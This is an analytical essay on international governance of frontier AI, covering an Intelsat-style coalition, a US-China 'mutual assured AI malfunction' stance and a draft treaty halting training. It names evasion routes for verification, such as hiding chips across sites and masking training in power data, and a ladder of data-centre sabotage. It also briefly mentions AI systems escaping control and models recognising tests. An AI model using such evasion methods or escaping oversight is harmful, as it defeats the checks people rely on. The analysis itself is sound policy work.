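|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of votes cast | They couldn't, because the United States had 61 |
| Fourteen listed matters, such as budgets, charges and the type of satellite | The American vote plus 12.5 | More than 26.5 of their 39 votes |
| Some of those matters, if 60 days had passed without agreement | The American vote plus 8.5 | More than 30.5 of their 39 votes |

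Britain, France and West Germany had 20.6 votes between them, so they could not block anything by themselves. The European members together had 30.5, enough to block a listed decision, but on the choice of satellite and several other matters they could do so for only 60 days. After that the United States needed 8.5 votes from other members, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many. Washington had insisted on including those three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. New members could reduce existing shares by at most 17% in total, so the American share could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6%.

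Allies still got much more than they would have by simply obeying the United States. The members settled most questions unanimously. Companies in member countries could bid for contracts, and members could use inventions from the jointly funded work without paying royalties. The treaty made an exception for rocket technology, which can also be used to deliver nuclear warheads. An AI coalition would have the same difficulty with model weights, which are the most useful and most dangerous thing to share.

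The American advantage didn't last, because Washington had secured favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. In COMSAT History's oral history *Abbott Washburn*, Washburn recalled that by the time of the renegotiation Intelsat had been "very much a creature of the United States" for six years. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and COMSAT had lost its role as Intelsat's manager by 1979.

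Forethought thinks allies could get better terms for AI than they got for satellites, because the United States now depends on them more. But AI matters far more to armed forces, which makes governments less willing to share it. Private companies also already own most of the chips and models, whereas COMSAT began with no network to give up. Intelsat's founders took two years to agree, which is several times longer than the present American lead in AI.

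### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought has also drafted an AI version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which it calls work in progress. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that followed certain rules, including non-members, would get 10%, and other investors could buy the remaining 23%.

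According to Forethought's summary, Washington could decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights.

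The two-thirds rule might not stop the United States from passing major decisions alone. If every share carried a vote, the United States and all eight other founders would together have 67%, barely enough to pass a major decision. But companies may buy shares without getting votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the rules counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. The requirement that six founders consent would then be the only real limit on the United States, so allies should bargain hardest for that clause.

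The order of June 2026 might have gone differently under such a clause. If cutting off members' citizens counted as a major decision, Washington would have needed five other founders to agree, and Canada's prime minister was already complaining. France isn't on Forethought's list of founders, so it would have had no part in the decision, although its president was among the order's harshest critics.

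### What allies can refuse

Until allies are given votes, they have to act through their export laws and their companies. Those laws reach less far than American law, and allies have been slow to use them. CSIS reports that the Netherlands and Japan announced controls on chipmaking equipment in March 2023 but did not enforce them until that summer. Chinese companies stockpiled equipment in the meantime. China imported $5 billion worth in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from those two countries. Unlike the American rules, the Dutch and Japanese rules also did not stop their own citizens from supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

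A company can also avoid export controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require licences for certain chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed, so Japanese firms began making them at subsidiaries in South Korea. Japanese law, unlike American law, could not restrict the chemicals once they were made abroad. A coalition that shares chips and equipment freely inside its borders would have this problem in every member state, because a rival needs only one supplier under weak rules.

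The existing forum for coordination, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can't fix this. Its 42 member countries, including Russia, agree on lists of sensitive exports by consensus. CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years. The arrangement's founding document also forbids directing it against any state. Washington has preferred to extend its own law. Since December 2024, it has restricted high-bandwidth memory even when a Korean company ships it from South Korea, though South Korea could be exempted if it adopts equivalent controls.

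Allies could also use their position against Washington. Forethought lists several threats they could make, including withholding lithography machines or chips, supplying China instead, and forbidding their citizens to work on American AI projects. It thinks these look unlikely now but would become more plausible if governments believed that superintelligence was close and that they might lose all influence over it.

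Refusing to sell machines is a weaker threat than ASML's monopoly suggests. It takes effect slowly, and most new machines go to TSMC, so Taiwan would suffer first. ASML also makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, so the United States could respond by withholding it. The threat is more useful for negotiating the terms of a coalition than for later disputes, when a vote would be more useful. It would also be stronger if several countries made it together. In 1963 and 1964 the European countries considered a rival satellite system, saw that they lacked the technology, and got better terms by bargaining with Washington as a bloc. The Dutch, Japanese and Koreans would start from a much stronger position than the Europeans did if they also bargained as a bloc.

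Taiwan has the most leverage but might gain the least from it. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

### Who counts as a democracy

Amodei wants a coalition of democracies because he fears that AI could make repression permanent. But some countries useful to such a coalition aren't democracies. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, has abundant energy and capital. In May 2025, it and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts.

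In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei considers countries that host data centres but don't develop frontier models less dangerous than China, but he notes that their governments could seize the data centres and use the AI in them for their own purposes. A coalition of the United States and its allies could treat the Emirates, one such host, as a customer and sell it access to models that run elsewhere. It could let American companies run data centres there under American security rules, without giving the Emirates a vote in the coalition. Or it could offer full membership if the Emirates accepted the ban on AI-powered repression and let inspectors verify compliance. The customer arrangement gives the coalition the most security, but it also gives the Emirates the least reason to refuse a Chinese offer. Full membership is the most consistent with Amodei's principles, but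 it depends on a monarchy's willingness to limit its own surveillance.

Intelsat avoided the problem by letting any member of the International Telecommunication Union join, whatever its form of government. Spain and Portugal, both dictatorships at the time, were among the founders, and later signatories included Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Open membership was tolerable for a system that carried telephone calls, but it would be much less tolerable for a technology that can monitor a whole population.

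A member that turns authoritarian is a harder case because it already has the chips. International organisations are bad at removing such members. The North Atlantic Treaty has no provision for expulsion, and Greece stayed in NATO under its military government from 1967 to 1974. Intelsat could treat a member as having withdrawn if it didn't pay its share, but not for what it did to its own citizens. An AI coalition would need to agree in advance on a test of members' conduct, such as whether courts can stop the government's use of AI. It would also need a way to cut off new chips that doesn't require a unanimous vote.

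That remedy works against a small member but would hardly work against the United States, which has most of the chips and laboratories. Current Affairs attacks the entente as a simplistic division between good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to the Trump administration's use of force abroad. Amodei acknowledges part of the problem. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That standard would also cover the United States, but his coalition has no procedure for applying it.

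Forethought argues that coalitions resist authoritarian drift better than single countries do, because each member fears the others and demands checks. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so the typical member would object if one leader tried to become one. The switches and divided weights it proposes are meant to make that objection effective. But a data centre has to decrypt the weights or otherwise make them usable to run a model, so a government that seized a working data centre might also get a working model. To prevent this, the switches would have to work within minutes, against the wishes of the country that controls the building.

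### Ding's charge of dogma

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, wrote a rebuttal of the 2028 paper in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions seven assumptions and compares the company's certainty to that of a church. Ding complains that the date for transformative AI has slipped to 2028 from the 2026 or 2027 that Amodei predicted in an earlier essay. This is not quite fair, since Anthropic expects such systems to have arrived by 2028, which is compatible with the earlier forecast.

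Ding's objection about adoption speed is more serious. Anthropic writes that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and none spread through economies and armies that quickly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States if their models were equally good, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of 12 to 24 months matters less. The main drawback of the controls, that they push China to build its own chip industry, would then matter more.

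Ding considers whether AI could improve itself very quickly, although one reader replied that he dismisses the possibility. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI had AI write all the code for a product, and the engineers spent their Fridays cleaning up after it. He infers that organisations will adapt slowly even when the technology advances quickly. That is a reasonable guess about hospitals and armies, but it is less convincing for hacking, where the AI can do the work itself, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, and the attacker has few colleagues to retrain. Ding's history is therefore a good reason to doubt that a short lead would decide a war, but it gives little reason to expect years of warning before AI does damage.

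Ding also doubts that a long American lead would be safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows only its own ability. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when ability matters little, but less dangerous when it matters more. Anthropic's claim, however, is about the distance between teams rather than their number, and neither Ding nor Anthropic offers much evidence for or against it.

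### If nobody controls the winner

Tegmark's objection applies even if Anthropic is right about China. He argues that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people, so if the United States races China to build it, "the only winners will be machines". A democratic coalition that won the race would have no more control over the AI than a dictatorship would. He points out that society demands numerical limits on risk before it allows an aircraft or a nuclear reactor to operate, and that no developer can offer such limits for AGI.

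Defenders of the coalition often answer that they fear permanent dictatorship more. Whether that is a good answer depends on two probabilities. Let *c* be the chance that people keep control of the most powerful systems, and *a* the chance that, if they do, a dictatorship ends up in charge. The chance of avoiding both disasters is

*c*(1 − *a*)

Suppose for illustration that without a coalition *c* is 80% and *a* is 50%, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. If a coalition that raced ahead could cut *a* to 20%, it would improve the odds as long as *c* stayed above 50%, because 0.5 × 0.8 is also 40%. Of two people who fear dictatorship equally, one who thinks the race would lower *c* to 70% should support the coalition, and one who thinks it would lower *c* to 30% should oppose it. This difference explains why appeals to the Chinese threat rarely persuade people who share Tegmark's view of control.

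Amodei's later proposals partly answer the objection. His 2024 entente included rapid development, but by June 2026 he wanted independent testers to examine every model above a certain size and governments to be able to block the dangerous ones. If the coalition used its lead for these checks, *c* might rise instead of falling. A test can find dangerous behaviour, but passing it doesn't give the numerical assurance that Tegmark wants, particularly for a system clever enough to recognise that it is being tested. Tegmark would have the United States and China both stop at tools they can control and live with today's nuclear stand-off, but Amodei doesn't want to rely on China to stop.

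### How the coalition looks from outside

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then responds in kind. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when outsiders can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because the same chips and models can find flaws in a country's own software or in its rival's, and outsiders can't tell which from a satellite photograph of a data centre.

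Amodei's coalition would make drones, cyberdefences and military AI together while denying China the means to match them. He says the coalition should be able to "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression. Even if Chinese leaders didn't expect an attack, they could see this as dangerous if they believed that in a few years they couldn't stop one. Forethought lists racing or conflict among the drawbacks of a project that leaves China out.

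Giving allies a vote on major deployments would help reassure Beijing, which could reasonably think a surprise attack less likely if six governments had to consent than if one president could order it. A coalition in which allies only follow American rules would not provide that reassurance, and it would add their factories to the American side.

Amodei would also reply that China can join. But members must give up AI-powered repression, and China's leaders may see that as a demand to change how they rule. Forethought asks less of outsiders. A country that trains no frontier model without permission, and doesn't attack members, would get part of the profits, access to approved models and a promise that the project's AI won't be used to violate its sovereignty. Beijing is more likely to accept those terms, though it would still have to trust an organisation in which Washington has most of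 the votes. The terms also wouldn't protect people in Xinjiang.

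## The case for control by the United States and China together

The United States and China train nearly all of the world's frontier models, so an agreement between them could cover the frontier without waiting for other countries to join. It would also include China, which a purely American or allied plan has to stay ahead of. But supporters of joint control can mean any of three quite different arrangements.

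Under shared safeguards, the United States and China both keep frontier AI and accept a few common rules about testing and use. Under mutual sabotage, each threatens to wreck any project that might give the other a monopoly. Under a joint halt, both stop training models above a fixed limit and make the rest of the world stop too.

### Shared safeguards

Shared safeguards require few concessions from either side. Each government keeps its own chips, data centres and models, and Washington can go on refusing to sell chips to Beijing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a rule that developers must test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it before releasing the model widely.

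States could also make promises about the military balance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers safeguards in computing hardware that might let a state assure others that its AI work won't undermine their nuclear deterrents. For example, the United States might promise not to use AI to find Chinese missile submarines. China would have trouble checking this, because software that picks out submarines in sonar recordings is similar to software that picks out whales.

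Shared safeguards suit people who mainly fear terrorists, accidents or a war that starts by mistake. But the race continues under them, so a rule about how to test a superintelligence does little for people who think nobody can yet control one.

### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the United States and China are already close to restraining each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a government to try to stop a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, because the government would be in danger whether the rival lost control of the system or kept it. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

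They describe a ladder of escalation that starts with spying on developers' messages. The next step is covert sabotage, in which hackers or coerced insiders spoil a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim may not notice the interference. If covert methods fail, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Defence is difficult because a large data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival can sabotage it during construction.

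Each state can therefore damage the other's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to preserve this vulnerability, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they limited missile defences. They propose that the two states build large data centres far from cities and agree on what each step of escalation means. They also expect the threat of sabotage to help governments demand inspections, which would show when a data centre is only running a chatbot.

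The comparison with nuclear weapons has a weakness, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out formally. Let *π* be the chance that a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *V* the value of winning, *D* the damage from retaliation and *I* the cost of the attempt. A first strike pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

If *π* is 10%, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, the prize must be worth more than 910. More destructive weapons raise *D*, which makes a first strike less attractive. In a race for AI that can dominate every rival, however, the winner faces no retaliation. Holding back doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely either, because the rival may cause one anyway. Fear of catastrophe then gives neither side a reason to wait.

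Hendrycks and his co-authors can answer that sabotage punishes a state before it wins, but this works only if the other side notices in time. They imagine automated researchers compressing a decade of AI progress into a year. At that speed, a rival would make five years' worth of progress while a government spent six months confirming its intelligence reports. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that AI may make surveillance and computer security so good that covert sabotage stops working. That would leave only missile strikes, and a government might have to choose between bombing a nuclear power and letting it win.

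### A joint halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. At the institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would last until researchers could build superintelligence safely, which the team thinks could take decades. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

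| Compute used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train the model |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Nobody may do it |

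The treaty would forbid training a new model with as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025.

The limit is low partly because training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, a training run at the limit would produce a model that now takes 27 times as much compute. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips. It allows narrower work, such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

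Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to put them in a declared facility within 120 days. The limit in the American rule of November 2026 is about 47 times higher. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but governments would update a register of the clusters every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip.

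An Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would run the system. Both would have to agree before it acted, and either could veto a decision of its technical staff. A company in California that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need a Chinese inspector's signature.

| Lever | Shared safeguards | Mutual sabotage | Joint halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and chips | Each state decides what it exports, even to the other | The same, but both keep chips from terrorists and pariah states | Both must approve equipment sales, and members refuse chips to outsiders |
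| Data centres | Each state controls its own | Each controls its own and can damage the other's | Inspectors have continuous access to all but the smallest |
| Models | Each state keeps its own and applies agreed rules | Each keeps its own, but neither can safely try for superintelligence | Old models keep running, and either state can stop a new one of medium size or larger |

### Finding the chips

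Inspectors can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Under the draft, owners report their clusters, and officials compare the reports with the sales records of Nvidia, Huawei and the companies that build servers. Foreign intelligence agencies check the results from outside. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations and waste heat of such a site.

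A missed cluster matters more the larger it is. Scher and his co-authors assume that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, so *n* of them reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ / (*n* × 10¹⁵) = 10⁹ / *n* seconds

| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
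| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Probably hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Harder still |

The 5,000 chips that the imagined Chinese company rented in Johor would reach the limit in just over two days. A hidden site with 1,000 chips is more worrying because it could break the ban in under two weeks and might well go undetected.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates how many chips a government might have available to hide. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, investigators can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them, and probably much of the remainder, which leaves about a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, a million in one building would draw 700 megawatts and be very hard to hide, so a government that wanted to cheat would do better to spread them over many sites. Even a site of 100,000 chips would be difficult to conceal, but investigators can't rule one out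 with full confidence.

### Inspecting the buildings

At a declared data centre, inspectors can count chips, match serial numbers and install cameras that show tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency does similar work at nuclear sites, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. These methods cannot detect chips that never reached a declared building. Military and intelligence data centres are another gap, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access there and relies more on automatic monitoring. A government would probably choose those buildings for a secret project.

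A state that suspects an undeclared site can ask for a challenge inspection. The country concerned must open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, and can face up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council decides by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep spying on each other, but the draft would be stronger with the convention's rule.

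### Detecting undeclared training

The operator of a declared data centre could train a forbidden model while claiming to answer customers' questions. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls at a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) bases a statistical test on this rhythm. It models ordinary inference, the work of answering questions, without the rhythm, so a sharp peak at one frequency suggests that the operator has switched to training. The test can fail if the electrical equipment between the chips and the meter suppresses that frequency, which removes the peak but leaves the rest of the power record looking normal. An operator might arrange this on purpose.

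Power data alone can't separate AI training from, say, a climate simulation, but adding other measurements helps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software using data on power, network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Accuracy falls when a developer splits a run among several providers. Software that misjudged 5% of honest workloads would also flag about 50 in every 1,000, and inspectors might have to look at the customers' code to clear them.

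Inspectors could instead make training physically difficult. Chips need much faster connections to train a large model than to run one, so linking them with slow cables would hinder training but still allow inference. This works as long as nobody learns to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft bans research on how to do so. Slow cables are also less effective against newer training methods in which most of the time goes to generating answers, which is itself inference.

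Baker and his co-authors describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

1. Security features inside the chips record what the chips do.
2. Devices on the network cables copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the operator's declaration.
3. Sensors measure power use, while trusted computers repeat part of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total.
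4. Whistleblowers report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies spy.

Operators can probably get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. A state also has to trust whoever made the chips, which is a problem when many of them come from its rival. The other three layers are nearly ready, but their value depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. These layers may also fail together. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a project, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87.5%. If all three depended on whether the same dozen engineers kept quiet, it could be close to 50%.

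Research is harder to monitor than training because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods for checking compliance with a research ban. The draft treaty would use interviews, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Its drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, which is few enough to follow. A small group working on an entirely new approach could still escape notice.

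If states don't trust the monitoring, they have cruder options. *The Closing Window* (2026) mentions letting rivals see every workload in full, or switching the chips off and letting foreign inspectors confirm it. Switching the chips off is convincing, but it also ends the useful services that run on them. A halt could therefore be much more disruptive than it looks on paper if verification research goes badly.

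Scher and his co-authors judged in August 2025 that existing models couldn't contribute much to building superintelligence, so their draft concentrates on training. If today's models can do a substantial part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which is much more intrusive.

### Export controls aimed at everyone else

Scher and his co-authors estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. A joint halt would therefore need export controls at least as strict as today's, but China would help enforce them. Treaty members could normally sell one another chips, while sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial. Chipmaking equipment would be more restricted, because a country could use it to make chips for years after leaving the treaty. Even a Dutch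 sale of a lithography machine to South Korea would need consent from both the United States and China.

China would have to police Huawei's exports as the United States polices Nvidia's, and the restrictions on AI exports that it proposed in October 2026 would give it some of the necessary powers. It would also have to deal with smuggling routes that have so far benefited it. The draft estimates that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the same traders could supply someone else. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but Beijing wouldn't accept it as a separate signatory. The draft suggests copying the arrangement for nuclear weapons, under which Taiwan allows international inspections although it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

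Deterrence through mutual sabotage works only on those with something to lose, so it must be combined with export controls. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both powers to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states. Shared safeguards could work with looser controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that if Washington could verify how foreigners used American chips, it might replace some bans on whole countries with conditions on use. China could then buy chips subject to inspection, though today's restrictions may affect the chances of reaching such a deal.

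### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) argues that the May meeting made discussion of AI more pragmatic. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of specialists' comments, was more doubtful about the new channels for dialogue.

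The two governments went further at the Washington summit in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they would establish a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The channel could matter if, for example, an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese hospitals, and Beijing had to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. But these agreements don't require either government to slow AI development or open its data centres to inspection.

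Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American chip rule took effect. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, along with other safeguards. The scope of the promise is unclear, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", a much smaller set. On either reading, it is broader than the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting included no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

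All of this falls under shared safeguards. The draft treaty proposal also outlines a path to the proposed halt, starting with declarations by heads of state, followed by secure channels between AI officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two governments have taken some early steps, but they don't yet tell each other when they start training a powerful model. They have another chance in December, when the leaders expect to meet at the G20 in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

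Trump's other statements make a joint halt seem unlikely. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Earlier in the autumn he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." These views are compatible with a promise between two governments, which creates no global authority, but not with a worldwide limit on training.

Xi, by contrast, said in Washington that AI must always stay "under human control", and in July he had called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong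 post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

An essay doesn't bind the Chinese government. Calls for shared rules also suit a country that is behind, because any slowdown would hold back the leader more. Still, a warning of human extinction doesn't appear in the party's main theory journal by accident, and the essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders have never considered the danger. Their actions would be better evidence. For example, an offer to let foreigners inspect a large Chinese data centre would require a concession from Beijing.

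### Cheating

Relying on a rival's word has failed before. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and secretly expanded its weapons programme, which included the anthrax laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The convention had no inspections. An AI treaty with inspections would work better, but the reward for cheating could be larger.

As in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, the temptation depends on how much danger leaders think victory would bring to the winner. Official Chinese and American statements about loss of control therefore matter equally to a treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that fear will be enough. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous abilities that a halt would forbid, and that states will break treaties that are not backed by a threat of force. The draft does permit members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a project that breaks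 the rules.

Cheating could also start below the national government. In 2016, environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. Officials in a Chinese city that depends on a local AI company might deceive inspectors in a similar way, and an American company might do so without any official's help.

A state could also leave openly, but it would have to give a year's notice and either surrender its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China being more obedient. The drafters mention a stronger option, in which each country installs switches that can permanently shut down the other's clusters, but neither government is likely to accept that soon.

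A weaker treaty could be better than none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that cooperation may be unnecessary if export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserve the American lead. But that lead was only a few months in 2026. An agreement that delayed a secret Chinese project by two years would give the United States more time than its current lead does, provided that American developers didn't use those years to race one another.

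### Repression

A joint regime would treat the Chinese Communist Party as a legitimate guardian of the world's most powerful technology. It would also leave the party free to use existing AI against its own people, because the draft treaty controls how people train models and contains little about policing. The draft could even help the party do so, because its presumption in favour of chip sales between members would let China buy more chips to run surveillance software. Governments would also track AI researchers, and an authoritarian government could easily use that power against dissidents.

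Scher and his co-authors acknowledge the risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of an aligned superintelligence, the most powerful technology ever made. They propose narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries. Baker and his co-authors would exempt small-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. These limits would reassure people in democracies more than people in China, who couldn't take their government to an independent court if it ignored the limits.

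The United States has signed treaties with repressive governments before. In 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missiles while Soviet dissidents were in prison camps, and few people now think it should have refused. Arms control did not make those prisoners worse off, but selling chips that Chinese police can use might harm dissidents in China. A joint regime should therefore keep export controls on surveillance technology even if it relaxes the others.

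### Two governments over everyone else

The draft invites every country to join but lets only the United States and China make decisions. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Any amendment that the United States and China both wanted would bind every member. The drafters expect that the council might admit more members, but the two founders would decide whom to admit. The United Kingdom has proposed a broader compact through the G20.

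A joint halt would be fairer in one respect than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers, because the training limit would apply to American and Chinese companies as much as to Kenyan ones. Shared safeguards would be less fair, because the two largest powers would keep frontier AI and could agree to prevent others from getting it.

Enforcement would be unequal under either arrangement. The draft allows attacks on data centres even in countries that never joined, and members promise not to retaliate if an attack meets the draft's conditions. The council reviews each attack afterwards but can condemn one only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a judgment against itself. The governments of countries such as Indonesia and Brazil would have reason to fear this power, while neither superpower could bomb the other without risking nuclear war.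 The drafters reply that a superintelligence built anywhere would endanger Indonesians and Brazilians too. The draft gives these governments no vote before an attack, though even a government that accepted the drafters' argument could reasonably ask for one.

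## Proposals to give access to any state that accepts common rules

Any list of trusted countries leaves out most of the world. Only ten countries, the nine founders in Forethought's plan and China, would have a founding vote in either that plan or a deal between the United States and China. The other 183 members of the United Nations include India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people. An alternative is to publish conditions and let any country that meets them buy advanced chips. Access would depend on what a country does about AI, such as testing models and admitting inspectors, and a country that stopped would lose it. Amodei's coalition would also admit new members, but it would judge how applicants govern as well as how they handle AI.

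### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has worked out the idea in detail. His 2024 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades.

The proposal starts with domestic regulation. A company planning a training run above about 10²⁶ FLOP would notify its government and, eventually, submit a risk assessment. It would also have to protect the model from theft, let auditors check how its data centres are used, and pass independent tests before release. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate the chips for such a run.

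Belfield's proposed **International AI Agency**, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would turn national rules into common standards and check compliance. It could begin with published documents and remote monitoring, and inspect data centres later. Belfield accepts that progress may be slow, since the IAEA took about thirteen years to settle its model inspection agreement. The agency would also help countries use AI for health and development.

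Under a **Secure Chips Agreement**, members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for nuclear material. The agreement would cover under 1% of high-end chips, and only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to participate actively. Belfield expects these governments to want the agreement, because a government that regulates its own AI companies has no reason to supply a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven.

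Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would share the cost of the largest training runs in a **public-private partnership**. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries have different levels of access. The data centres would be in the United States, and the US government would make the decisions. Allies could object or leave, but they probably wouldn't have a vote.

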